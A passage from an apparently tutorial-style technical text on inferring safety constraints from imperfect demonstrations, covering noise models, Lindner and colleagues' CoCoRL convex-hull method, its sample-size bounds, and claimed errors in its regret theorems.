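Other definitions describe demonstrators by probabilities. Under Boltzmann rationality, better behaviour is exponentially more likely, and a number β controls how sharply the probability rises. At β = 0 all behaviour is equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches perfection. The definition can apply to whole policies, to trajectories or to single actions (∝ means "is proportional to"):

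policies: p(π) ∝ exp(β G(π))

trajectories: P(τ) ∝ exp(β R(τ))

actions: π(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

With noise over policies, the demonstrator draws one policy and keeps to it. With noise over trajectories, the demonstrator draws a new trajectory for each run, and with noise over actions, a new action at each step. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) show in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that trajectory noise is equivalent to following a single randomised policy, so once an observer knows the current state, the demonstrator's past actions don't help predict the next one.

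Noise over trajectories still differs from noise over actions. Suppose a driver reaches a fork where the left branch leads to one road and the right branch leads to nine, and all ten roads are equally good. With trajectory noise, each road is equally likely, so the driver turns right 90% of the time. With action noise, the two branches have the same Q-value, so the driver turns right half the time.

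In all three versions, β has no meaning without a reward scale, because multiplying every reward by 60 has the same effect as multiplying β by 60. For example, if β = 1 and the reward is measured in minutes, a route one minute slower than the best is e⁻¹, or 37%, as likely to be chosen, which describes a careless driver. If the same reward is measured in seconds, the ratio is e⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶, which describes a nearly infallible one.

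Scobee and Sastry drop β from their formulas "without loss of generality", assuming the reward already has the right scale. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also omits β from the trajectory version. Omitting β is harmless when a learner estimates the reward, because the estimated weights can grow or shrink to fit the demonstrations. But constraint inference usually takes the reward as given, so the choice of units determines how skilled the demonstrators are assumed to be.

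The number of alternatives also matters. If there is one best trajectory and 10,000 others that are each worse by 1, a demonstrator with β = 5 takes the best one 1.5% of the time. With a single alternative, the same demonstrator would take the best one 99% of the time.

### The average loss from noise over policies

For noise over policies, β can be converted into an average value gap once we decide what "equally likely" means at β = 0. Policies form a continuous space, and spreading probability evenly over action probabilities gives a different result from spreading it evenly over feature expectations. Laidlaw and Dragan include this choice in their definition as a "base measure". Lindner and colleagues, whose convergence theorem for imperfect demonstrators uses noise over policies, integrate over policies without specifying a base measure.

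Suppose the spread is even over feature expectations and the value is a weighted sum of the features. The safe set is then a d-dimensional region with flat sides, and the best safe policy lies at a corner, v. Assume that it is the only best policy and that the corner is simple, which means that exactly d sides meet there and d edges lead away from it. Any nearby safe policy can be reached from v by moving a distance tᵢ ≥ 0 along the direction of each edge i. If the value falls by aᵢ for each unit of distance along edge i, then:

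G(π) = G(v) − (a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + a_d t_d)

Substituting this into exp(β G(π)) gives a product with one factor for each edge:

p(π) ∝ exp(−βa₁t₁) × exp(−βa₂t₂) × … × exp(−βa_d t_d)

Measuring position by the distances tᵢ rescales all volumes by the same factor, so it does not change the probabilities. When β is large, almost all the probability lies close to the corner and the far sides of the safe set hardly matter. Each tᵢ then has an exponential distribution with mean 1/(βaᵢ). The loss along edge i is aᵢtᵢ, which has mean 1/β because aᵢ cancels. Adding up the d edges gives:

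expected loss ≈ d/β

The average loss doesn't depend on the steepness of the value or the angles of the corner. In the speed example d is 1, so β = 10 gives an average loss of 0.1 and an average speed of 0.9. A problem with 20 features would need β = 200 for the same average loss, so a given β describes a much worse demonstrator when there are more features.

The approximation fails when β is small. At β = 1, it gives the fast driver an average loss of 1, but the exact value is 0.42. However large β is, the demonstrator has zero probability of choosing the best corner exactly.

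### Per-step corruption

Sriraman and colleagues define a noisy expert by the chance of an error at each step:

π_η(a|s) = (1 − η) π*(a|s) + η ν(a|s)

Here π* is the clean expert, the policy the demonstrator intends to follow. η is again the noise rate, and ν gives the probabilities of the actions that replace the intended ones. Suppose the fast driver intends to travel at speed 1 throughout, but in 20% of steps the speed is a random number between 0 and 1. The average speed is then 0.9.

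A driver who travels at a steady 0.9 does not fit this description if the intended speed is 1, because the driver would have to travel at 1 in at least a share 1 − η of steps. The definition can accommodate this driver if the intended speed is 0.9, but then the clean expert is not optimal. The formula does not require π* to be a good policy, so a proof that relies on its quality must assume it separately. The formula also allows the same behaviour to be divided into intention and noise in several ways. Sriraman and colleagues give an example in which a learner that does not know η and ν cannot identify the clean expert.

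The noise rate does not involve rewards, so it has no problem of scale or shift, but it also can't be used to calculate the loss unless someone specifies how much each error reduces the reward. Even a low rate can affect most trajectories. At 1% per step, only about 37% of 100-step trajectories are free of corruption. Noise sometimes picks the intended action by chance, but this raises the share of trajectories that look perfect only a little. If the noise chooses evenly among four actions, including the intended one, about 47% of trajectories contain no wrong action.

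### Three hard cases

Three example drivers illustrate how the definitions differ. The first travels at a speed of 0.9 on every trip. The second travels at 1 on 99 trips in 100, but makes a serious mistake on the other and averages 0.1. The third always takes a route worth 0.9, with a travel time of 1.11, and drives it perfectly, although another route is worth 1 and has a travel time of 1.

| Definition | Always slightly slow | Rare large errors | Stuck on a good route |
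|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap | Fits if ε is at least 0.1 | Fits if ε is at least 0.009 | Fits if ε is at least 0.1 |
| Slack factor | Fits if s is at least 0.11 | Fits only if s is at least 9 | Fits if s is at least 0.11 |
| KKT conditions | Residual of 0.1 | Residual of 0 on good trips, 0.9 on bad ones | Residual of 0 |
| Boltzmann, over policies | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Boltzmann, over trajectories or actions | Poor fit over many trips | Poor fit | Poor fit over many trips |
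| Per-step corruption | Does not fit if π* is optimal | Fits with η = 0.01, if a trip is one step | Does not fit if π* is optimal |

The driver with rare large errors has the smallest value gap of the three but needs by far the largest slack factor. The value gap is an average over trips, whereas Chou and colleagues' slack factor must cover every demonstration, and this driver's bad trip takes ten times as long as it should. If the definition used average travel time instead, s would only need to be 0.09.

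Noise over trajectories cannot easily describe this driver, whose average speed is 0.1 on one trip in 100. With β = 100, the average loss is about right, at 0.01, but a speed of 0.1 or less has a probability of around 10⁻³⁹. Lowering β to about 3.9 makes such trips common enough but raises the average loss to about 0.24, so the model predicts mediocre driving on ordinary days. A single β determines how often errors of each size occur, and this driver's errors do not follow that pattern.

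The driver on the second-best route passes the KKT test perfectly, because no small change to one route turns it into the other. The test is meant to accept such routes, and it suits demonstrators who have refined a plan without looking for alternatives. Models that redraw the route on each trip fit this driver poorly. With β = 10 and only two routes, each draw has a 27% chance of picking the worse one. Someone who redraws every morning has about a 0.14% chance of taking it five days running, whereas someone who draws once and keeps that route has a 27% chance.

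Laidlaw and Dragan use a similar case to argue for modeling noise over policies rather than over trajectories. A person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is better. The trajectory model still predicts route B with high confidence for the fifth day, because the first four days don't affect its prediction. The policy model predicts route A. The slow driver differs from the trajectory model in a similar way, since the model predicts speeds that vary from trip to trip and this driver's speed never varies.

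### Can errors break the constraints?

A definition of approximate optimality must also settle whether the noise affects safety, and the size of ε, s, β or η does not decide this. In Lindner and colleagues' definition the noise never makes a demonstrator unsafe:

p(π) ∝ exp(β G(π)) if π is in F, and p(π) = 0 otherwise

With β = 10, the fast driver's speed averages 0.9 and could be 0.5 or 0.99. The driver makes mistakes about how to drive well but never exceeds the limit of 1.

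Scobee and Sastry apply the same idea to trajectories and give zero probability to any that contains a forbidden state or action. So do *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021). Chou and colleagues' slack factor likewise applies only to demonstrations that satisfy every constraint.

Methods based on the KKT conditions differ on whether an approximately optimal demonstration may violate the constraints. Chou and colleagues' 2020 method relaxes stationarity and complementary slackness but requires feasibility, as does *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023). *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes that demonstrations satisfy the conditions "within a tolerance",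 but also requires them to stay inside the safe set. Keshavarz and colleagues, however, include constraint violations among their residuals, so a driver at 1.05 can be approximately optimal, with a violation of 0.05. Rickenbach and colleagues add that measurement noise can make a safe trajectory look unsafe in the recording, a problem that existing methods commonly do not account for.

Per-step corruption does not rule out unsafe demonstrations. Sriraman and colleagues' setting has no constraints, and ν can be any distribution, including one that favours dangerous actions.

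Assuming that demonstrations are noisy but always safe is reasonable when something other than the demonstrator's skill enforces the safety limit, such as a speed governor on the car or a reliable filter that removes unsafe recordings. It may also suit people who rule out the forbidden plans and then settle for a good enough one. It is much less plausible when the noise comes from unsteady hands or delayed controls, which can push a robot across a safety boundary as easily as away from it. Lindner and colleagues list this assumption as one of their method's main limitations.

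Without the rule that unsafe policies have probability zero, the formula rewards speed and contains no limit, so the driver speeds almost always rather than only occasionally. If the car can reach a speed of 2 and β is 10, the driver exceeds the limit with a probability of 99.995%. To describe someone who tries to obey the limit and sometimes fails, a model has to add the noise after the driver has chosen a safe plan. Whether the result is safe then depends on the margin the driver leaves. If an error raises the speed to 3 in 1% of steps, a driver who otherwise travels at 1 averages 1.02 and breaks the limit, but one who otherwise travels at 0.95 averages 0.97 and stays within it.

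## Safety from mixing safe demonstrations

A learner can guarantee that its policy is safe even if the demonstrators are not good at their tasks, as long as they stay within the safety limits and the learner has a list of the features that determine the costs. Lindner and colleagues used this approach in Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), presented at AISTATS in 2024. The learner is not given the costs, the thresholds or the demonstrators' rewards.

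### From demonstrations to a safe set

Suppose three drivers differ in two features, average speed (x) and the share of time spent close to another car (y), both on a scale from 0 to 1. One driver stays parked, at (0, 0). A cautious driver is at (0.4, 0) and a brisk one at (0.9, 0.3). All three obey the same limits, which the learner does not know.

CoCoRL estimates these points, the drivers' feature expectations, by averaging each driver's recorded trips. It then takes the convex hull of the points, the set of all their weighted averages, as the inferred safe set, S. With two features, the hull is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points, in this case a triangle.

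The next step describes S by its faces, which are edges in two dimensions. The triangle consists of the points that satisfy:

y ≥ 0,  y ≤ x/3,  0.6x − y ≤ 0.24

Each inequality limits a weighted sum of the features, so it has the same form as a cost constraint. The learner can replace the unknown constraints with these inequalities, add the reward for a new task, and solve the resulting constrained decision problem with a standard algorithm.

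The learned constraints may not resemble the real ones. Suppose the only real constraint is y ≤ 0.35. The learned inequality y ≤ x/3 also rules out driving slowly near other cars, because none of the three drivers did it.

Listing the faces is easy with two features but soon requires a lot of computation as features are added. With four features, the hull of 200 points can have up to 19,700 faces, and the maximum rises steeply with more. A learner can avoid the list by treating the weights in the average as extra unknowns and requiring the new policy's feature expectations to equal that average.

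If the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features, its highest value over S is always reached at a corner, and each corner corresponds to a demonstrator. A passenger who values a trip at x − y does best with the brisk driver's habits (0.6), and one who values it at x − 2y does best with the cautious driver's (0.4). Optimisation therefore only finds a policy that matches the most suitable demonstrator. It can do more when the reward also depends on something else, such as the destination, because many policies correspond to each point of the triangle and the learner can choose one that goes where the passenger wants.

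### Why every policy in the hull is safe

The proof takes a few lines. Let cost j be a weighted sum of the features with weights θⱼ, so that Jⱼ(π) = θⱼ·f(π). If f(π) lies in the hull of k demonstrations, there are weights λ₁, …, λₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, such that f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + … + λₖf(πₖ). Then:

Jⱼ(π) = θⱼ·f(π) = λ₁Jⱼ(π₁) + … + λₖJⱼ(πₖ) ≤ λ₁ξⱼ + … + λₖξⱼ = ξⱼ

The inequality holds because every demonstrator is safe. The same weights λ apply to every cost, so the new policy meets all the thresholds.

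The demonstrators' rewards do not appear anywhere in the proof. A driver who dawdles or gets lost supplies a valid point as long as the driver stays safe, and an extra safe demonstration can only enlarge S or leave it unchanged. (An unsafe demonstration can also enlarge it, into territory that is not safe.)

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the features determine the costs. A learner that picks one driver at random before each trip and copies that driver throughout needs no assumption about the features, because its expected cost is the weighted average of the drivers' expected costs, whatever those costs depend on. But S also includes policies that are not mixtures of this kind, and the proof covers them only if the features determine the costs. Whether a car ran a red light, for example, can't be determined from speed and closeness. A policy that runs red lights could have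 the same feature expectations as the cautious driver, who always stops at them, and CoCoRL would certify it.

Small errors in the features can cause only a limited violation of the safety threshold. Suppose the weighted sum of features differs from the true cost by at most e at each step. The discounted total can then be wrong by up to e/(1−γ) for the demonstrators and by the same amount for the new policy, so the new policy exceeds the threshold by at most 2e/(1−γ). With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the excess is at most 0.2.

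### Why the learner cannot certify more

Lindner and colleagues also prove that S is as large as it can be without further assumptions. If a policy's point lies outside the hull, a flat boundary separates it from all the demonstrated points. In other words, some weights θ and some threshold ξ satisfy:

θ·f(πᵢ) ≤ ξ for every demonstrator i, but θ·f(π) > ξ

This could be the real constraint, for all the learner knows. Every demonstrator would be safe under it and the new policy would not.

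The result can seem too cautious. A driver at (0.9, 0.2) is as fast as the brisk driver and keeps further away from other cars, yet the point lies outside the triangle. The rule 0.6x − y ≤ 0.24 would forbid this driver, because it lets driving close to other cars compensate for speed. A learner that has no information about the costs can't exclude this rule, even though nobody would write it. If the learner may assume that more speed or more closeness never lowers a cost, it can certify this driver and every other policy that has no more of either feature than some point in S.

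Assuming that the demonstrators are exactly optimal does not enlarge S by itself. Their rewards are unknown and could all be zero everywhere, which would make every safe policy optimal. The assumption becomes informative when the learner also knows something about the rewards. For instance, Zhang and colleagues' method assumes the reward is known in its main setting. It uses a learned model of the environment to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more, and treats that behaviour as evidence of where the constraint lies.

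### Why inferring a reward is not enough

It might seem simpler to infer a reward that explains the demonstrations and train the new policy on that. As the example of the risky and cautious routes showed, this can fail even with an exactly optimal demonstrator. Lindner and colleagues give a starker case with a single state and two actions, which can be called left and right. Suppose one cost charges 1 for each step to the left, another charges 1 for each step to the right, and neither total may exceed half its maximum. If p is the probability of going left, the constraints are:

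p ≤ ½ and 1 − p ≤ ½

The only safe policy is p = ½. It is exactly optimal whatever the demonstrator's reward is, because it has no safe competitor.

If the inferred reward is a for left and b for right, the expected reward per step is pa + (1 − p)b. Because this is linear in p, the demonstrator's policy is optimal only if a = b. But then every policy is optimal, including always going left, which reaches twice the threshold. Reinforcement learning algorithms often return a deterministic policy, and both deterministic policies are unsafe here, whereas in the two-route example always taking the cautious route was safe. CoCoRL handles this case correctly because the hull of one point is that point, so the only policy it certifies is p = ½.

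In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same difficulty in a problem where the designer knows all the requirements, so it does not come from having to infer the reward. An agent moves between a central region and two outer ones. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the remaining time as possible in the centre. From the centre it can move to either outer region, and from an outer region it can stay or return. Choosing between the available actions with equal probability gives each region a third of the agent's time, which is optimal.

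No fixed reward makes this policy uniquely optimal. Suppose a step in the centre earns 1 and a step in each outer region earns a weight that the designer chooses. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the centre as often as possible and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the outer regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same and every policy is optimal.

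Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting the weights while the agent runs. When the agent has neglected a region, that region's weight rises until the agent switches to a policy that goes there. In a test with 1,000 runs of ten steps, no single policy that the agent followed met the requirements, but on average it spent the required third of its time in one of the outer regions. However, the size of each adjustment depends on how far the agent has fallen short of the thresholds, so the method needs information that a learner that has only watched demonstrations does not have.

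Another way to break the tie is to reward the learner for acting randomly, as maximum-entropy methods do. When left and right have equal rewards, the learner chooses each half the time and so copies the demonstrator safely. This safety does not last when the task changes. Suppose a new task adds a reward of 1 for going left, and the learner chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their rewards. It then goes left 73% of the time, above the limit of 50%. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues more generally for building safety explicitly into reward inference, because the learned rewards otherwise transfer poorly to new tasks.

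A learner could also skip rewards and treat every action that demonstrators took as safe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses a version of this idea. It assigns high estimated values to demonstrated state-action pairs and tries to keep the values of other pairs lower. This approach makes sense for hard constraints, where an action is either allowed in a state or not. It doesn't help in the one-state example, because the demonstrator takes both actions and the danger is in taking either too often.

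### How many recordings the guarantee needs

The safety proof uses the demonstrators' true feature expectations, but a learner has only averages over recorded trajectories. These averages can overestimate a demonstrator's cost, which extends the estimated hull beyond the true one. The guarantee must then allow for a small violation, denoted here by ε, which does not refer to a value gap.

Suppose the learner has n_traj independent trajectories from each of k demonstrators, and there are n costs, each between 0 and 1 per step. The discounted total for one trajectory is then between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Let Ĵⱼ(πᵢ) be the average total of cost j over demonstrator i's recordings. The learner can't calculate this number, because it doesn't know the cost, but the proof can still use it. If Ĵⱼ(πᵢ) is at most ε above the true Jⱼ(πᵢ) for every cost and every demonstrator, then any policy in the estimated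 hull satisfies:

Jⱼ(π) = λ₁Ĵⱼ(π₁) + … + λₖĴⱼ(πₖ) ≤ ξⱼ + ε

It remains to find how many trajectories make this likely. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far a quantity that depends on many independent inputs is likely to stray from its mean. For an average of N independent numbers that each lie in an interval of width R, the inequality gives:

P(average ≥ mean + ε) ≤ exp(−2Nε²/R²)

Here N is n_traj and R is 1/(1−γ). There are nk averages, one for each pair of a cost and a demonstrator, so the probability that any of them is more than ε too high is at most nk·exp(−2n_traj ε²(1−γ)²). Keeping this below δ requires:

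n_traj > log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ)²)

With 4 constraints, 200 demonstrators, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the learner needs about 1,940 trajectories from each demonstrator, or nearly 390,000 in total. The logarithm of 4 × 200/0.05 is 9.68, and the denominator is 0.005.

The bound that Lindner and colleagues print is lower:

n_traj > d log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ))

With d = 4 features, this gives about 770 trajectories per demonstrator. However, the printed proof applies McDiarmid's inequality without squaring the range R, which it takes to be d/(1−γ). Squaring it would give about 31,000 trajectories. The square is necessary because the number of trajectories should not depend on the units of cost. If the units are a hundred times smaller, ε and R both become a hundred times larger, which leaves R²/ε² unchanged but reduces R/ε² by a factor of 100. The factor d disappears if each cost lies between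 0 and 1 per step, whatever the number of features. The error changes how much data the guarantee needs, but with enough data the estimated hull is still safe to within any chosen ε.

The corrected formula depends on ε and γ only through ε(1−γ), which is the violation as a share of the largest possible total cost. In the example the largest total is 10, so a violation of 0.5 is 5% of it. Reducing this share to 1% would take about 48,400 trajectories per demonstrator. With 100 per demonstrator, the formula guarantees only a violation below 22%. The number of demonstrators matters much less because it appears inside the logarithm. With ten times as many demonstrators, each would need to provide about 24% more trajectories.

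These figures cover the worst case, in which costs vary as widely as possible between trajectories, and many problems are easier. If every trajectory must meet the thresholds, the learner can treat each one as a safe point. The proof for the hull then applies exactly to the recorded points, with no error from averaging the demonstrations.

A demonstrator's habits can also change between recordings, as long as each version of the policy is safe, because the average then estimates a mixture of safe policies, which is safe. For the same reason, a learner with only a few trajectories per person can pool trajectories from several people, such as everyone driving to the same place. Pooling reduces the estimation error but also shrinks S, since the average of a group's policies lies inside their convex hull.

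The new policy's feature expectations may also need to be estimated, which adds a second error. This error is easier to reduce if the learner has a simulator. In related work, *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives conditions under which a learned constraint keeps the learner safe on unseen tasks, but its analysis leaves out all errors from having finitely many samples.

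### The guaranteed hull

In some applications, even a small violation is unacceptable. The learner can't lower each threshold by ε, because it doesn't know the thresholds or the costs. Lindner and colleagues offer a more conservative construction, the guaranteed hull. The learner draws a region around each estimated point, large enough that, with high probability, every true point lies in its region. The guaranteed hull is the set of points that are in the convex hull no matter where in their regions the true points lie. When the regions do contain the true points, the guaranteed hull lies inside the true hull, so every point in it is safe without any allowance for ε.

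In the speed example, suppose a learner estimates two drivers' average speeds as 0.2 and 0.9, each to within 0.05. The ordinary hull runs from 0.2 to 0.9. The slower driver's true speed could be as high as 0.25 and the faster driver's as low as 0.85, so the guaranteed hull runs only from 0.25 to 0.85, which excludes both estimates. If the estimates had been 0.85 and 0.9, with the same margins, the guaranteed hull would be empty.

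The guaranteed hull is more likely to be empty when there are more features. Two points in a plane form a line segment, and even a tiny sideways shift moves the whole segment off its old position. No point stays on the segment for every possible shift, so the guaranteed hull is empty however small the uncertainty. In general, when the regions have some width in every direction, a learner with d features needs more than d demonstrators to certify anything this way, and enough trajectories to make the regions small compared with the differences between demonstrators.

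### New tasks and new environments

The safety proof does not use the transition probabilities, so the inferred safe set remains valid in a different environment as long as the features, cost weights, thresholds and discount factor stay the same. The learner has to compute each policy's feature expectations in the new environment and check whether they lie in the original safe set. Sometimes no policy passes this check. On a busier road, for example, every policy that moves the car at all might spend more time close to other cars than any demonstrator did.

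Learned penalties offer less protection when the task changes, as in the example of the short route and the detour. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared such penalties with explicit cost functions. Penalties take fewer samples to learn. The bound on the number of samples is smaller by a factor that includes (1−γ)², a hundredfold reduction at γ = 0.9. They then tested both methods in four gridworlds where the reward for reaching the goal was 2 to 15 times as large as before and the agent moved at random in 10% of steps, up from 5%. Policies trained with the old penalties entered forbidden cells because the larger reward outweighed the penalty, while policies trained with the explicit costs learned to avoid those cells.

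Yue and colleagues prove that explicit costs remain safe for hard constraints where the old and new forbidden regions overlap. They warn that the guarantee does not extend to limits on expected cost, where changes in the environment can offset a learned cost just as they can offset a penalty. CoCoRL deals with limits on expected cost but avoids this problem because it doesn't choose one candidate. Every policy in its safe set satisfies all the linear constraints that every demonstrator satisfies, which always include the true ones.

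The condition that the cost weights stay the same can fail in a less obvious way. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that inverse constraint learning tends to recover the states from which failure is inevitable, not just those where it has already happened. Those states depend on the system that produced the data. For example, a car with good brakes that is 20 metres from a wall can stop in time at a speed at which a heavier car would hit it.

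CoCoRL has a similar weakness if its features measure warning signs instead of the harm itself. For example, time spent close to other cars may predict collisions well for the demonstrators' cars but badly for a lorry, so a lorry that spends the same time close to other cars could have far more collisions. If collisions are one of the features, the lorry's extra collisions change its feature expectations and put its policy outside the safe set.

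### Experiments

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in 10-by-10 gridworlds, with 100 random seeds, and in a simulation of a car at an intersection, with 5 seeds. Both experiments also tested transfer to new goals and to environments with different dynamics. The constraints CoCoRL learned led to safe driving and transferred to the new settings, while the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often performed poorly and produced unsafe policies.

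In the driving simulation, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach a high return. With few demonstrations, the safe set is small and the car is more likely to need the fallback controller, which stops it before the intersection. A lack of data therefore tends to lower the return before it makes the car less safe.

The gridworld results are the stronger evidence, because five seeds give little information about rare failures. A method that stayed within every limit in five independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 runs and no failures, that figure falls to 3%.

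All the demonstrations were synthetic, which makes it possible to ensure that every demonstrator obeys the constraints. Nobody can ensure this for recordings of ordinary traffic. The method also received features in which the costs were linear. An engineer working with real recordings would have to choose the features, and couldn't tell from the demonstrations if the list left out something like red lights, because drivers who always stop at them behave the same way whether or not stopping is required.

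## How near the learned policy comes to the best safe one

A safe set built from demonstrations can be too small to be useful. If a learner has observed only parked drivers, it can certify only staying parked as safe. Regret against the best safe policy measures how much reward this caution loses, and it depends on what the demonstrators wanted and how well they pursued it. Lindner and colleagues prove one theorem about CoCoRL's regret for exactly optimal demonstrators and state another for demonstrators with Boltzmann noise. The second theorem contains an error, and correcting it changes the guarantee.

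### Exactly optimal demonstrations

The first result, Theorem 3, assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of the features, so some corner of the safe set is always optimal. An exactly optimal demonstrator is at a corner unless several policies tie for best. If a demonstrator is at the corner that is best for the new task, the inferred safe set contains that corner and the regret is zero.

The theorem also assumes that the demonstrators' rewards and the new task's reward are independent draws from the same distribution. Let P(v) be the probability that a reward from this distribution is highest at corner v. The new task needs corner v with probability P(v), and all k demonstrators miss that corner with probability (1 − P(v))ᵏ. Therefore:

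P(regret > 0) ≤ the sum of P(v)(1 − P(v))ᵏ over all corners v

If the safe set has at most N corners, Theorem 3 guarantees that this probability is at most δ once:

k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

With 4 corners and δ = 0.05, the learner needs 349 demonstrations.

A different last step in the proof would require far fewer demonstrations. The proof makes each term of the sum smaller than δ/N, and drops the factor P(v) from the larger terms to do so. Statisticians call the whole sum the expected missing mass, the probability that the next draw is not already in the sample. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) proves that it is at most N/(ek) when k is greater than N. This bound reduces the requirement from 349 demonstrations to 30, whatever the distribution of goals. If the four corners are equally likely, 11 are enough. The hardest case has one common goal and several rare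 ones. If three corners have a probability of 1/30 each and the fourth has 0.9, there is still a 3.7% chance after 29 demonstrations that nobody has shown the corner the new task needs.

Real problems can have far more than four corners. Lindner and colleagues note that the number typically grows like n^(d/2) for n constraints and d features, with d/2 rounded down. Limits on what is possible in the environment also add corners. Their gridworlds have 100 cells and 5 actions, which gives 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, each of them a corner before the constraints are applied. A bound based on that count is useless, but CoCoRL still converged to the best safe policy. One likely reason is that the demonstrators in each grid had similar goals. They shared 20 goal cells, and their rewards for each cell varied around the average with a standard deviation of only 0.1.

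The theorem also counts any positive regret as a failure. When a safe set has many corners, the corner next to the best one is often nearly as good. This may explain why, in simpler single-state tests, CoCoRL needed more demonstrations as the number of features rose but not noticeably more as the number of constraints rose.

Ties need separate treatment. A driver who doesn't care about speed can choose 0.5 and be exactly optimal without being at a corner. Lindner and colleagues exclude such cases with a mild extra assumption. The rest of the proof also works with ties included if N counts the possible sets of equally good policies instead of the corners, because any demonstration from the set that is best for the new task gives zero regret.

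### Why the demonstrators' goals must vary

In the speed example, where the limit is 1, suppose every demonstrator is a fast driver and exactly optimal. They all travel at 1, so the inferred safe set contains only that speed, even after a million demonstrations. A new driver who prefers to go slowly then gets the legal speed that is worst for them, though adding one slow demonstrator would solve the problem.

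In the driving simulation, the choice of features affects how varied the demonstrations must be. In one test, Lindner and colleagues gave CoCoRL demonstrations of left and right turns only, then set it the task of driving straight ahead. If the route had been one of the features, every policy in the inferred safe set would have turned left or right. They used only four features: speeding, driving too close to another car, colliding and leaving the road. They say the method also works with the full set of features, but needs more, and more diverse, demonstrations to learn that the other features are safe.

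Leaving out the route is sensible if an engineer already knows that it doesn't affect safety. But Theorem 3 then doesn't cover this experiment, because the rewards depended on the route, velocity and heading, none of which were among the four features. CoCoRL still reached high returns with about 200 demonstrations, which is evidence that the method can work outside the theorem's assumptions.

Research on inferring rewards has also found that variety matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares 200 gridworld layouts and finds that how precisely a learner can identify the reward depends on which directions in feature space the comparisons between behaviours cover, not on the amount of feedback.

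Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that variety among demonstrators can replace skill in some reward-learning problems. Their learner is given an upper limit on each demonstrator's value gap and rejects any reward under which a demonstrator's gap would exceed that limit. One theorem gives a good result when the demonstrators, or mixtures of them, come close to the best behaviour. Another applies even when no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided the limits are accurate and the demonstrators' mistakes differ enough that every badly wrong reward would put at least one demonstrator over their limit.

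CoCoRL cannot benefit from variety in this way, because under Theorem 3's assumptions it never does better than the best demonstrator. A learner that has inferred the reward can look for better policies than anyone demonstrated, but Kim and colleagues study problems without safety constraints, so their theorems do not establish whether those policies would be safe.

### A bound that worsens as demonstrators improve

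Theorem 4 replaces exact optimality with Boltzmann noise over safe policies, where a larger β means a more skilled demonstrator. It states that the probability of any regret is at most δ once:

k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − exp(−βd/(1−γ)))

The table shows what this requires with 4 corners, δ = 0.05, d = 2 and γ = 0.

| β | Demonstrations required |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 |
| 1 | 31 |
| 2 | 238 |
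| 5 | about 96,500 |

The required number of demonstrations rises as the demonstrators get better, when it should fall. At β = 0.001 the demonstrators choose almost at random, yet the theorem requires only one demonstration. That cannot be right, because the safe set inferred from one demonstration is a single point. At β = 5 the demonstrators are much better, but the theorem requires thousands of times more demonstrations. A larger discount factor γ also raises the requirement, which is about 2.1 billion demonstrations at γ = 0.9 and β = 1.

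The trouble starts with how the proof uses Lemma 3, which states that every safe policy π satisfies:

p(π) ≥ exp(−βd/(1−γ))

Here p is a probability density because the safe policies form a continuous set, but the proof of Theorem 4 treats it as the probability that a demonstrator chooses one exact corner. The last line of the lemma's printed proof also has d² where the statement has d, but that slip is not the cause of the problem.

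The speed example with β = 0 shows the difference between a density and a probability. The driver picks a speed between 0 and 1 uniformly at random, so the density is 1 everywhere, which matches the lemma. If that density were a probability, the driver would be certain to travel at exactly 0 and also certain to travel at exactly 1, but the true probability of each is zero. The regret is therefore positive after any finite number of Boltzmann demonstrations, except in trivial cases such as a reward that is the same for every policy.

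This error explains why the bound is too low when β is small. When β is large, the bound is too high because the proof of Lemma 3 relies on drivers reaching each corner by mistake, and such mistakes become rarer as the drivers improve. The lemma has to hold for every demonstrator and every corner, including a slow driver and the top legal speed, so its proof doesn't use the fact that fast drivers are trying to reach that speed.

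Restricting demonstrators to a finite list of policies repairs the argument, because each policy then has a positive probability. Suppose a fast driver can choose only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. At β = 0 the driver chooses 1 with a probability of 1/11, so 32 such drivers are needed for a 95% chance that at least one chooses 1. At β = 10 the probability is 63% and three drivers are enough, so the number needed now falls as the drivers improve.

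The paper's experiments would not have exposed the error, because Lindner and colleagues produced their demonstrations with optimisation algorithms, without Boltzmann noise.

### What remains true for noisy demonstrators

A correct result can start from the fact that, with linear rewards, CoCoRL does exactly as well as the best demonstrator for the new task, as Lindner and colleagues point out. So, with every value measured by the new task's reward:

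regret = the smallest value gap among the k demonstrators

The rest of this derivation is not in their paper. If the demonstrators are independent and share the new task's goal, the regret exceeds t only if all of them have gaps larger than t:

P(regret > t) = P(one demonstrator's gap > t)ᵏ

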